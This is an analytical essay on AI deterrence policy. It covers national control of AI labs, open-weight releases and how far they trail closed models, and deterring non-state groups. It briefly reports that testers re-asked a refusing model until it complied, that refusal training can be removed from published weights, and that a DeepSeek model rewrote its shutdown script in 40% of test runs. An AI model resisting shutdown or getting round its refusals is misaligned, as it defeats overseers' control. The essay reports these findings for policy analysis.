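Companies can also restrain themselves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay does little when its competitors keep going. A foreign government also cannot count on such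 a delay, since Anthropic chose to wait and could decide to start again. Still, it shows that a chief executive may be the person who can stop a training run fastest, and a rival government could warn that person directly.

### Beijing's hold over its companies

China's government probably has more informal control over its companies. Few Chinese executives would expect to win an open dispute with it over a training run. In November 2020, regulators halted the planned record-breaking share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. The Communist Party also has branches inside large private companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

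It is less clear that Beijing would know when to step in. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security reviews for many services offered to the public, but exempt companies that develop models without offering them publicly. Those rules would not cover a company's secret project, although officials could learn of it in other ways. In November 2026 the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

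Beijing's willingness to stop a project would depend on why it was dangerous. That same month an essay in the party journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. A government that believes this has its own reasons to stop a project it can't control, but much less reason to stop one that is going well and might end American dominance.

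Informal power also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. It leaves few documents, so an American lawyer would struggle to prove that Beijing had effective control of a particular project. American officials may assume it did anyway and treat any dangerous Chinese project as Beijing's decision. If a laboratory had hidden its work from Beijing, Washington would be punishing a government that never had the chance to comply.

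### Should governments take over the laboratories?

One response is that deterrence can't work until governments control their laboratories. A promise by Washington to stay below some limit means little if any one of several companies can break it. State control would give a rival one decision-maker to threaten and bargain with. It would also reduce competition at home. Miles Brundage argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

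The opposing view is that nationalisation would look like what rivals are trying to deter. MAIM is meant to deter a state's bid for AI dominance, and a government that takes over its best laboratories turns several commercial projects into one state project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials could hardly see a takeover with that label as a safety measure. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert who accused the NSA of "nationalising" encryption research, made a different objection in Geo News, that foreign companies would carry on with the research.

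When a government takes over its AI laboratories, how much this should alarm a rival depends on what else the government does. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington plans a dash for dominance. A government planning one would take over its laboratories 80% of the time, and a government that only wanted control would do so 30% of the time. After a takeover, China should raise its estimate to 40%. If Washington also invites foreign inspectors, which a government planning a dash would do 10% of the time and one that only wanted control would do 50% of the time, the estimate falls to 12%, below the original 20%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that secrecy is a bigger problem than state ownership.

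Governments could instead take the power to stop a project without running it. A licence that Washington can withdraw would meet the rival's main need, and it would not make the company's work attributable to the state under Article 8. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe go further in the same collection, proposing an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware that would let outsiders tell military AI from civilian. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets and government contracts. But the cartel would mainly separate military systems from civilian ones, and rivals would also fear a superintelligence built by a civilian company.

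### An American firm, researchers in London and a data centre in Norway

Suppose an American company designs a frontier model in London and trains it in Norway. China wants the project stopped and must decide whom to threaten.

The International Law Commission accepts that several states can share responsibility for the same conduct, but each answers for its own obligations. Norway would have a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm others. Britain and the United States might have failed to take reasonable care. None of the three would be responsible merely because the project existed.

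The practical differences are larger:

| Government | What it could do | How the company could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Cut off the data centre's power within hours | Resume elsewhere from a saved copy |
| Britain | Stop work in the London office | Move the work to American staff |
| United States | Order the company to stop everywhere and block its supply of chips | Fight the order in court or try to move abroad |

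If finding another data centre takes three months and replacing the London team takes one, Norway and Britain can only delay the project, while the United States could end it. American decisions can also affect the London team. Reuters reports that the NSA's proposed clearance rules would make companies seek exemptions for foreign experts or restrict key research to American staff.

If China threatened all three governments equally, each would have a reason to wait for the others to act. By the formula for the volunteer's dilemma, if a government loses a quarter as much by stopping the project as it gains by avoiding punishment, each of the three acts half the time, and nobody acts in one case out of eight. Threatening Norway alone would avoid this problem, but the training run could still move, and the threat would draw in the United States because Norway is a NATO ally.

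China should therefore direct its main threat at Washington, which has the most power over the company and the most to lose from a wider conflict. It should also privately tell Norway what it knows, since a host country may know how much electricity a customer uses but not what it is training, and ask Norway to be ready to cut the power if Washington agrees to a halt. Norway would come first if the company had already moved its ownership, staff and chips out of American reach, because it would then be the government best able to stop the run, though only until the company finished training or published the model's weights.

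## What happens to deterrence once a capable model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), sabotage can no longer take the model away from anyone. A rival can still punish the developer or restrict the chips needed to run many copies, but a threat meant to keep others from getting the model has to work before release. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. By early December, neither the United States nor China had banned the release of open-weight models, though China had begun requiring developers to register some of them before release.

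### Why publication is permanent

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once others have copied the weights, destroying every Z.ai data centre would leave those copies intact. Sabotage could delay Z.ai's next model, but it could not remove the capability already released, and MAIM depends on a rival being able to remove the capability it fears.

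A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options once it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it, according to *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

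### The developer's choice

Let *B* be what a developer gains by publishing, such as users, prestige and favour with its government. Let *C* be the cost of punishment and *p* the chance that somebody imposes it. Publishing pays if

*B* > *pC*

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 50, a rival must make the chance of punishment greater than 20% to prevent release. A rival that offers customers a cheap alternative might cut *B* to 5, and then a chance above 10% is enough.

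| | What a rival can do before release | What it can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Offer competing models, close its own market, or sabotage the model so that there is nothing to publish | Reduce later income, but not the reputation and users already gained |
| *p* | Announce a limit and show that it can identify the publisher | Carry out the threat, which can influence only later releases |
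| *C* | Threaten sanctions or a loss of chips | Impose them, without recovering the model |

Once the weights are public, punishment hurts the rival but doesn't remove the model. It can only deter the next release, so a government that cares mainly about this one has little reason to follow through. The developer knows this, which lowers *p*, the probability of punishment, from the start.

Threats of sabotage can also lead developers to publish their models. Suppose a finished model is worth 10 to its developer if it stays private and 6 if published, and *s* is the chance that a rival will destroy the private version. A published model is safe from sabotage, so with no punishment for publishing, the developer does better to publish once *s* exceeds 40%. An expected punishment *pC* of 3 raises that threshold to 70%. A state that threatens to sabotage closed projects therefore needs a separate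 threat against publication, or it may cause the spread it wants to prevent.

### How far open models trail

Open models trailed closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, which compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. This test is lenient, and requiring a strictly higher score raises the gap to six months.

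AISI tested models' hacking ability by giving each one five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It also ran models ten times each through simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

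The later findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are similar.

| Test | Open models trail by |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
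| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests that developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that testers often run open models through outside providers who may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

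It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while Epoch's general index showed it growing from an average of three months to four. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

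The open models that led the general and hacking tests all came from China. In Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, against 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems. China's share of all open releases would be much less informative, because Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025, many of them tiny. China's lead makes deterrence simpler in one respect, since a government worried about the strongest open models can address most of its threats to Beijing, although Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral also publish weights.

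### How much time the gap allows

Suppose an American company releases a closed model with a dangerous ability, and an open model matches it six months later. If foreign governments need two months to understand what the closed model can do and another month to agree on a response, they have three months in which a threat could still keep the ability from spreading. If the open model arrives after four months, they have only one month. Governments that learned about the ability while the company was still testing it would have longer.

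The short gap between closed and open models also limits what sabotage of a closed project can achieve. A company that lost its best model but kept its chips could download an open one and start again a few months behind. Delaney's argument for MAIM requires attacks that delay the leader by at least six months, and destroying a model might barely do that when a substitute is four to seven months behind. To cause a longer delay, an attack would have to destroy chips as well, or destroy an unreleased model far ahead of any public one.

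There is even less time to stop an open developer. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is little time for an intelligence agency to confirm the danger and for a president to act on it. A saboteur would also have to find every copy of the weights. And an attack on a company that had voluntarily delayed would lead the next one to publish without warning.

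### What the weights don't include

People can run and modify an open model, and they can also train other models on its output, which is called distillation. The owner of a closed model can restrict the access that distillation requires, but the publisher of an open model cannot. Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October 2026 after reporting industrial-scale attempts, as Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

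Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the chips needed to run it. GLM-5 needs about ten Nvidia H100 chips just to hold its parameters in memory at one byte each. A hospital or a criminal gang could rent that many, but an intelligence recursion would require enough chips to run a huge number of copies doing research at once, along with the experiments they propose. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model.

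Training a successor also takes chips, though fewer than the leaders use. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25, or about 11 times as many. An export ban would therefore have to reduce chip supply drastically to stop a developer that gets within months of the frontier on a tenth of the compute. GLM-5 can also run on chips from Huawei, which the US government doesn't control.

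How much leverage moves to compute depends on what the user wants to do:

- **A single attack.** AISI put the price of one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand attempts with the cheaper model would cost about $12,000, so restricting chips would hardly matter.
- **A national research effort.** Running huge numbers of copies, or training the next model, needs large data centres, which governments can see and suppliers can cut off.

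Leverage over any particular ability also shrinks over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. A new ability might therefore reach downloadable models after about half a year and home computers soon after.

The United States is already trying to control compute overseas. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

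### Does publication arm dangerous users?

Those who want to restrict open weights argue that publication gives dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can monitor or stop. This assumes that open models are already good enough to matter, and in hacking they are. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The model was months behind the frontier, which supports CNAS's case for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far they trail. This evidence covers only hacking, and AISI warns against using its own tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

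The argument also assumes that attackers gain more than defenders do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replied that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox case supports Papadatos's point, since attackers could still have struck after the developers had written the fixes but before users installed them. A large company with its own security team is better placed to use the same tools for defence.

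Publishing a model's weights can also make accidents more likely. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of runs, but in only 12% when the provider's filters were on. Someone running a downloaded copy doesn't have those filters, so the 40% figure is more relevant to an open release.

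Publishing a model's weights largely ends control over small groups, but some control remains over companies and states that need large amounts of compute.

### Does publication make the race calmer?

The opposing argument is that a monopoly on superintelligence is worth less if close copies are available to everyone. A country would then have less reason to race, and its rivals would have less reason to strike. The inequality from the opening section shows how this might work. Rearranged, it says that a threat of sabotage deters a project if

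*p* > (*w* − *h*)/(*w* − *s*)

where *p* is now the chance that sabotage works, *w* the value of winning, *h* the value of halting and *s* the value of trying and suffering sabotage. With closed models, these values might be 1, 0.2 and 0, and sabotage would have to work more than 80% of the time. If open models are widely available, winning is worth less and halting costs less. With *w* at 0.8 and *h* at 0.5, a 38% chance is enough.

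But a sabotaged developer can fall back on the same open models. If that raises *s* to 0.3, the required chance goes back up to 60%. Publication still helps deterrence in this example, but only about half as much. The figures are invented. Publication could make deterrence harder if open models helped a sabotaged developer more than they helped a country that stayed out of the race.

A larger problem is that open copies may not stay close to the leading models. If one company's AI research sped up to four times its present pace, a six-month lead would equal 24 months of progress at the old rate. Open developers also depend partly on the leaders. A joint report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If a company used its best system only for its own research, others could not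 extract that system's capabilities. The calming effect of open weights is therefore weakest in a secret dash for superintelligence, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

There is little evidence for the argument so far. Epoch estimates that the gap averaged only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and the United States and China kept racing. Without open models, they might have raced harder, or they might have raced anyway for the same reasons. Cheap Chinese models also take customers from American companies, which could leave those companies with less money for the race or make them more determined to stay ahead.

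Publication removes one motive for war, because no state gains much by attacking a laboratory to destroy a model that is already public. But the prospect of publication creates a motive to strike just before release, because a government that could tolerate a rival state having a dangerous model might not tolerate everyone having it.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The US government has mostly avoided punishing publication. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. In July 2026 officials were discussing security warnings and limits on government purchases instead. Zhou reports that by mid-October Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. A new voluntary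 White House review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly leaves out open models.

In June CNAS noted that Washington had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024. Its six recommendations mostly concern testing, warnings and cooperation with allies. One asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. The department had published only three, each weeks or months late. Faster assessments would help defenders, but they would still arrive after the weights were public. CNAS then scheduled a public debate for September 3 on how the United States should regulate open models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) also lists a commentary, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose proposals would go further and put Chinese developers on the defensive. Another commentary warns that an open model that passes a badly drawn safety limit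 will spread worldwide.

The House committee's November report describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Its chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. Unlike that equipment, a published model cannot be taken back from people who want to misuse it. The committee's main headings include building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use and penalizing illicit extraction. In the developer's inequality, a good American alternative would lower *B*. The proposed penalties would raise the cost of distillation, but a developer that trained without it could still publish anything.

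Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. The US government could probably stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model and federal agencies from buying access to it, but it could hardly stop people from copying a file. A US ban on use would also do nothing about copies in other countries.

Beijing has gone further towards controlling release. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability". In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

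On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would simplify licences for open-source exports and exempt technology already in the public domain. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict tools that find security flaws. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had delayed because the model was skilled at finding such flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

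Because public technology is exempt, a developer that expects strict final rules has a reason to publish early. Beijing partly closed this gap by requiring companies to register certain transfers immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration lets officials object before release, but there is no public sign that they have used it to block a model.

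DeepSeek adopted its own rules on December 3. It must now approve publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model on its website, and it will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. Such comparisons make sense for a single release, because a model no better than what is already available adds little danger, but the standard could drift over many releases. If each new open model can be up to 5% more capable than the last, six releases could raise capability by 34%, though no single step looks dangerous.

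### Threatening a state that allows releases

Suppose Washington told Beijing that it would stop all AI chip sales to China if a Chinese company published a model above an agreed level of hacking or biological ability. Beijing would then face the same kind of choice as the developer. It would do better to block the release if it expected to lose more from the cut-off than it would gain from allowing publication.

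This threat has some advantages over MAIM. Beijing would lose fairly little by complying, because it would be giving up one publication rather than its hopes of superintelligence. The company could still sell access to the model through its website, which the draft Chinese rules do not restrict either. China's government knows its main developers and has considerable power over them. Publication is also a public, dated event, so there would be little dispute about whether somebody had crossed the line, although the proof would come too late to stop the model from spreading.

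Washington's will to carry out the threat is the weaker part. A chip cut-off would hurt American companies and might end the fragile trade truce. As in the chain-store game, Washington's best reason to follow through would be to deter later releases. But it hasn't punished the releases so far, which would make a sudden threat harder to believe. A promise might work better, with chip sales continuing only while Beijing tests models before release and blocks those that fail.

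Beijing may want some of the same limits. Its draft controls are partly meant to keep AI that writes malicious software from threatening critical infrastructure. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use these to agree on a test that developers must pass before publishing, and to exchange warnings during a period like Z.ai's two-week delay.

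Any such deal would have to cover American developers too, since Beijing is unlikely to block a Chinese model while an American company publishes an equally capable one. The deal could also fail if a third country, such as France, allowed a release that China and the United States had both forbidden, because people in those two countries would then have the model too. It would also fail if an employee leaked the weights under a false name, and governments would have to trace the leak before they could punish anyone.

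## Can groups without territory be deterred?

Unlike an anonymous leaker, a group without territory can be hard to punish even when everyone knows who it is, because it has no country to threaten. Governments can still deter many such groups by threatening their money, their freedom or their cause. Governments have to keep dangerous tools away from groups that no threat would stop, and published models make that harder.

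### What territory gives a deterrer

A country offers a deterrer something to strike, such as a port or a data centre. It also has a government that can understand a threat and order people to comply, and a population that would suffer if it didn't. Groups without territory lack some or all of this. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, quote the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that terrorists "lack a return address". But the groups that matter for AI differ in how much they have to lose:

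- A network that trains a model on scattered machines has no single site to strike, but it usually has an organiser, and its contributors live under ordinary law.
- A criminal group has members who fear prison and money that police can seize.
- A terrorist organisation may have members willing to die, but it still has leaders, funds, supporters and a political aim.

### Networks that train models on scattered machines

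Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Decentralised training lets distant machines work longer between exchanges, so ordinary internet connections are enough. In 2024 the San Francisco company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips across three continents. In early 2026 contributors to Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for computing work, trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

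Training a model of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives the first and third figures in the last column. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | How developers trained it | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered machines, from scratch | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Scattered machines, starting from Alibaba's open QwQ-32B | 32 billion | Not comparable |
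| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered machines, from scratch | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Data centres | About 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Data centres | Not published | 6.6 × 10^25 |

Covenant-72B used about a twelfth as much computing as Kimi K2.5 and less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5. The largest training runs on scattered machines grew about eightfold in roughly a year and a half. At that pace, they would need three to four more years to reach the scale of GPT-5, which is already more than a year old. This trend is based on only two runs, but it suggests that no such network is close to building a frontier model from scratch.

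A scattered network can adapt a published model much more easily than it can train one from scratch. INTELLECT-2's contributors started with a model that Alibaba had already trained and improved it by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. This method suits a scattered network because machines can make the attempts separately. The more immediate risk is therefore that such a network makes a strong open-weight model more dangerous.

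Sabotage would do little to such a network. Disabling one of 50 equal contributors would slow a run by about 2%. But most contributors probably have only a small stake in the project, so modest threats could persuade them to leave. A 2% monthly chance of a $100,000 fine is an expected loss of $2,000 a month, so someone who earns $1,000 a month from a network would do better to quit. Contributors who believe in the project would be harder to persuade. Governments can also threaten the organiser. Prime Intellect has an office, employees and investors, so the US government could deal with it like any other company.

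### Criminal groups

Bove (2020) notes that criminals usually want to avoid being held to account, while terrorists care mostly about their organisation and its goals. A criminal gang therefore has a reason to avoid attacks that would bring an intelligence agency after it. In 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. It then announced that it wanted to make money, not create problems for society. American investigators recovered part of the ransom, and the group said it was shutting down, though security researchers suspected that some members carried on under another name.

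Better defences can deter gangs too, by making attacks less likely to succeed. In *Testing Deterrence by Denial*, Stein and Levi (2023) review criminology experiments and find that physical barriers and human guards deter offenders, while public surveillance works less well. Studies of individual offenders, gangs and mafias also suggest that protecting one target doesn't simply send attackers to another.

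Cheap AI weakens this kind of deterrence. A gang will attempt an attack if

*p* > (*c* + *aJ*)/*R*

where *p* is the chance of success, *c* the cost of an attempt, *a* the chance of arrest, *J* how much the gang would lose by arrest, and *R* the ransom. Suppose the ransom is $1 million and the gang has no fear of arrest. If an attempt costs $100,000, defenders need only keep the chance of success below 10%. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, they must keep it below 0.1%. But if each attempt also carries a 1% chance of an arrest that the gang would pay $5 million to avoid, the threshold rises to 5.1%. As attacks get cheaper, deterrence depends more on the chance of arrest, and a gang in a country that won't arrest it has little to fear.

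### Can anyone deter terrorists?

After the September 11 attacks, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence could not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva break this argument into three claims: terrorists are irrational, they want their goals too much to fear punishment, and nobody can find them.

*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, but argued that governments could influence many of the people al-Qaeda depended on. Osama bin Laden might be beyond persuasion, but a wealthy donor had a lot to lose. The study treats al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathisers, each open to different influences, from offers of cooperation to military attack. It found that even hardened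 terrorists dislike operational risk, since a bomber who accepts death may still be unwilling to die in an attack that fails.

Trager and Zagorcheva add that a plot is easier to deter at an early stage. Someone will take part only if the value of a successful attack, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds the expected punishment. Suppose a supporter values success at 100 and would lose 50 if caught. On the eve of an attack with a 90% chance of success, even certain capture would not deter them. When the plot is only an idea, with a 10% chance of success, a 20% chance of capture is enough. A government worried about AI-designed pathogens might therefore do better to threaten people who look for materials than people who already have a weapon. But the method fails against a true fanatic. A supporter who valued success at 1,000 would join even the early plot, however certain their capture.

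For highly motivated groups, Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening their political goals. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which sought self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines and had opened its main camp to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. The Philippine army captured the camp in 2000, but the group fought on. After September 11, the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation and later to withhold $30 million earmarked for its region. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. By 2004 it was helping the Philippine army fight the militant group Abu Sayyaf. The United States had little stake in who governed the region, so it could offer to stay out, and the MILF had a cause to protect. A similar bargain might persuade a separatist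 group not to help anyone build weapons with AI.

Trager and Zagorcheva also consider a government that faces several groups but can pursue only one. If it threatens all of them, each may expect it to be too busy with the others. It could instead promise to pursue whichever group proves most dangerous, which gives each a reason to be slightly less violent than the rest. Governments could apply the same rule to AI networks by responding to the most dangerous release. The rule would probably work badly on groups that compete for notoriety, because they want to be seen as the most dangerous.

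*Deterring Rational Fanatics* (Wilner, 2015) argues that September 11 is poor evidence against deterrence because Washington had never clearly threatened al-Qaeda. Wilner writes that terrorists may be stateless but are not "asset-less", since they value their leaders, training, equipment, allies and reputation. Besides punishment and denial, he considers delegitimisation, which means undermining the beliefs that make violence acceptable to a group's supporters.

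### What the record shows

Wilner studied the Taliban before and after the killing of four of its leaders in 2007 and 2008. Afterwards suicide bombings fell by more than 30%, the group's bombs worked less well, and it chose targets that were less well defended. But suicide attacks need skilled organisers, so they may have fallen because the Taliban had become less able to carry them out. *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* finds that strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders did not reduce the number of attacks it made worldwide. Documents from bin Laden's compound, described in War on the Rocks, indicate that American strikes weakened the organisation and drove it from its haven in Pakistan, though slowly and incompletely.

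Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, in *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (2023), reported from data on 28 European countries that higher arrest and conviction rates were associated with less terrorism. Fitzgerald could not reproduce the result in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values* (2024). The original study's main measure of attacks was above zero even in countries that had none, and 57% of its claimed observations depended on undisclosed guesses for missing data. After Fitzgerald corrected these problems and adjusted for testing several hypotheses at once, no statistically significant effect remained.

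*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* finds that imprisonment consistently reduced terrorism in monthly Israeli data from 2009 to 2023. But prison also stops attackers from striking again while they are held, so this doesn't show that it deterred anyone else. Punishment can also provoke revenge, a risk that criminologist Gary LaFree stresses in Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Efforts to Deter Terrorism* (2006).

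Apparent successes in deterrence can end suddenly. In 1996 Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but in the summer of 2006 the two sides went to war. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial* (2017), Kirchofer described Israel's border with Gaza as mostly quiet and credited this partly to Israel's success in making attacks fail. In October 2023 Hamas crossed that border and killed about 1,200 people. Trager and Zagorcheva had warned that a group may seem deterred while it prepares a larger strike.

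The MILF case has lasted better. The group signed a peace agreement in 2014 and later led an autonomous regional government. But its break with foreign militants was incomplete. In 2015 Philippine police killed a bomb-maker linked to Jemaah Islamiah in an area where MILF fighters operated, and some of those fighters joined a battle in which 44 police officers died.

The MILF, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Taliban all had land, bases or a population to protect. Their cases are therefore much better evidence that governments can influence armed movements with a home than that they can deter scattered cells without one. The record on such cells consists mostly of plots that police stopped. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets over 25 years and found that most, especially the domestic ones, were uncovered through ordinary police work.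 Those plotters had not been deterred, and nobody can count the people who were deterred from ever starting a plot.

### Deterrence or disruption?

Much of what scholars call deterring terrorism looks like ordinary policing and defence. Rühle (2020), in *In Defense of Deterrence*, warns that applying the term so widely causes confusion. Critics object that a government can't deter a group it intends to destroy, because the group gains nothing by holding back. In *Fencing in Warfare*, Wilner replies that governments can threaten many people around a group, and can deter particular kinds of attack even while fighting it. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, argues that defeating a group is not in itself deterrence, but that a group may have been deterred if it gives up seeking biological weapons while the war goes on.

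Fear of punishment may restrain a group even when it has a dangerous model. If a group holds back only because it lacks such a model, it will act as soon as it gets one, so governments have to keep up their defences as open models improve.

The MAIM proposal largely accepts that deterrence can't handle such groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrain rival states by influencing their intent, but because rogue actors are less predictable, they want to limit those actors' capabilities. Their strategy has three parts:

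- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and features that let a chip report its location.
- **Information.** Companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and leaks.
- **Safeguards.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who wants access to risky abilities.

MAIM depends on this separate strategy because, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede, clear warnings between states have little value if extremists acquire large stocks of chips. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, and argue that AI could help a similar group do far worse. The threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter a cult that expected the world to end. James Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence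 between states, but he too worries that it could widen access to weapons of mass destruction.

To deter groups without territory, Davis and Jenkins proposed making people in the Middle East aware that smallpox released in the United States would soon spread to their own region. A pathogen designed with AI would also spread to a group's own supporters. That prospect might deter a nationalist movement, but it is unlikely to deter a cult like Aum.

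### Pressure on suppliers and hosts

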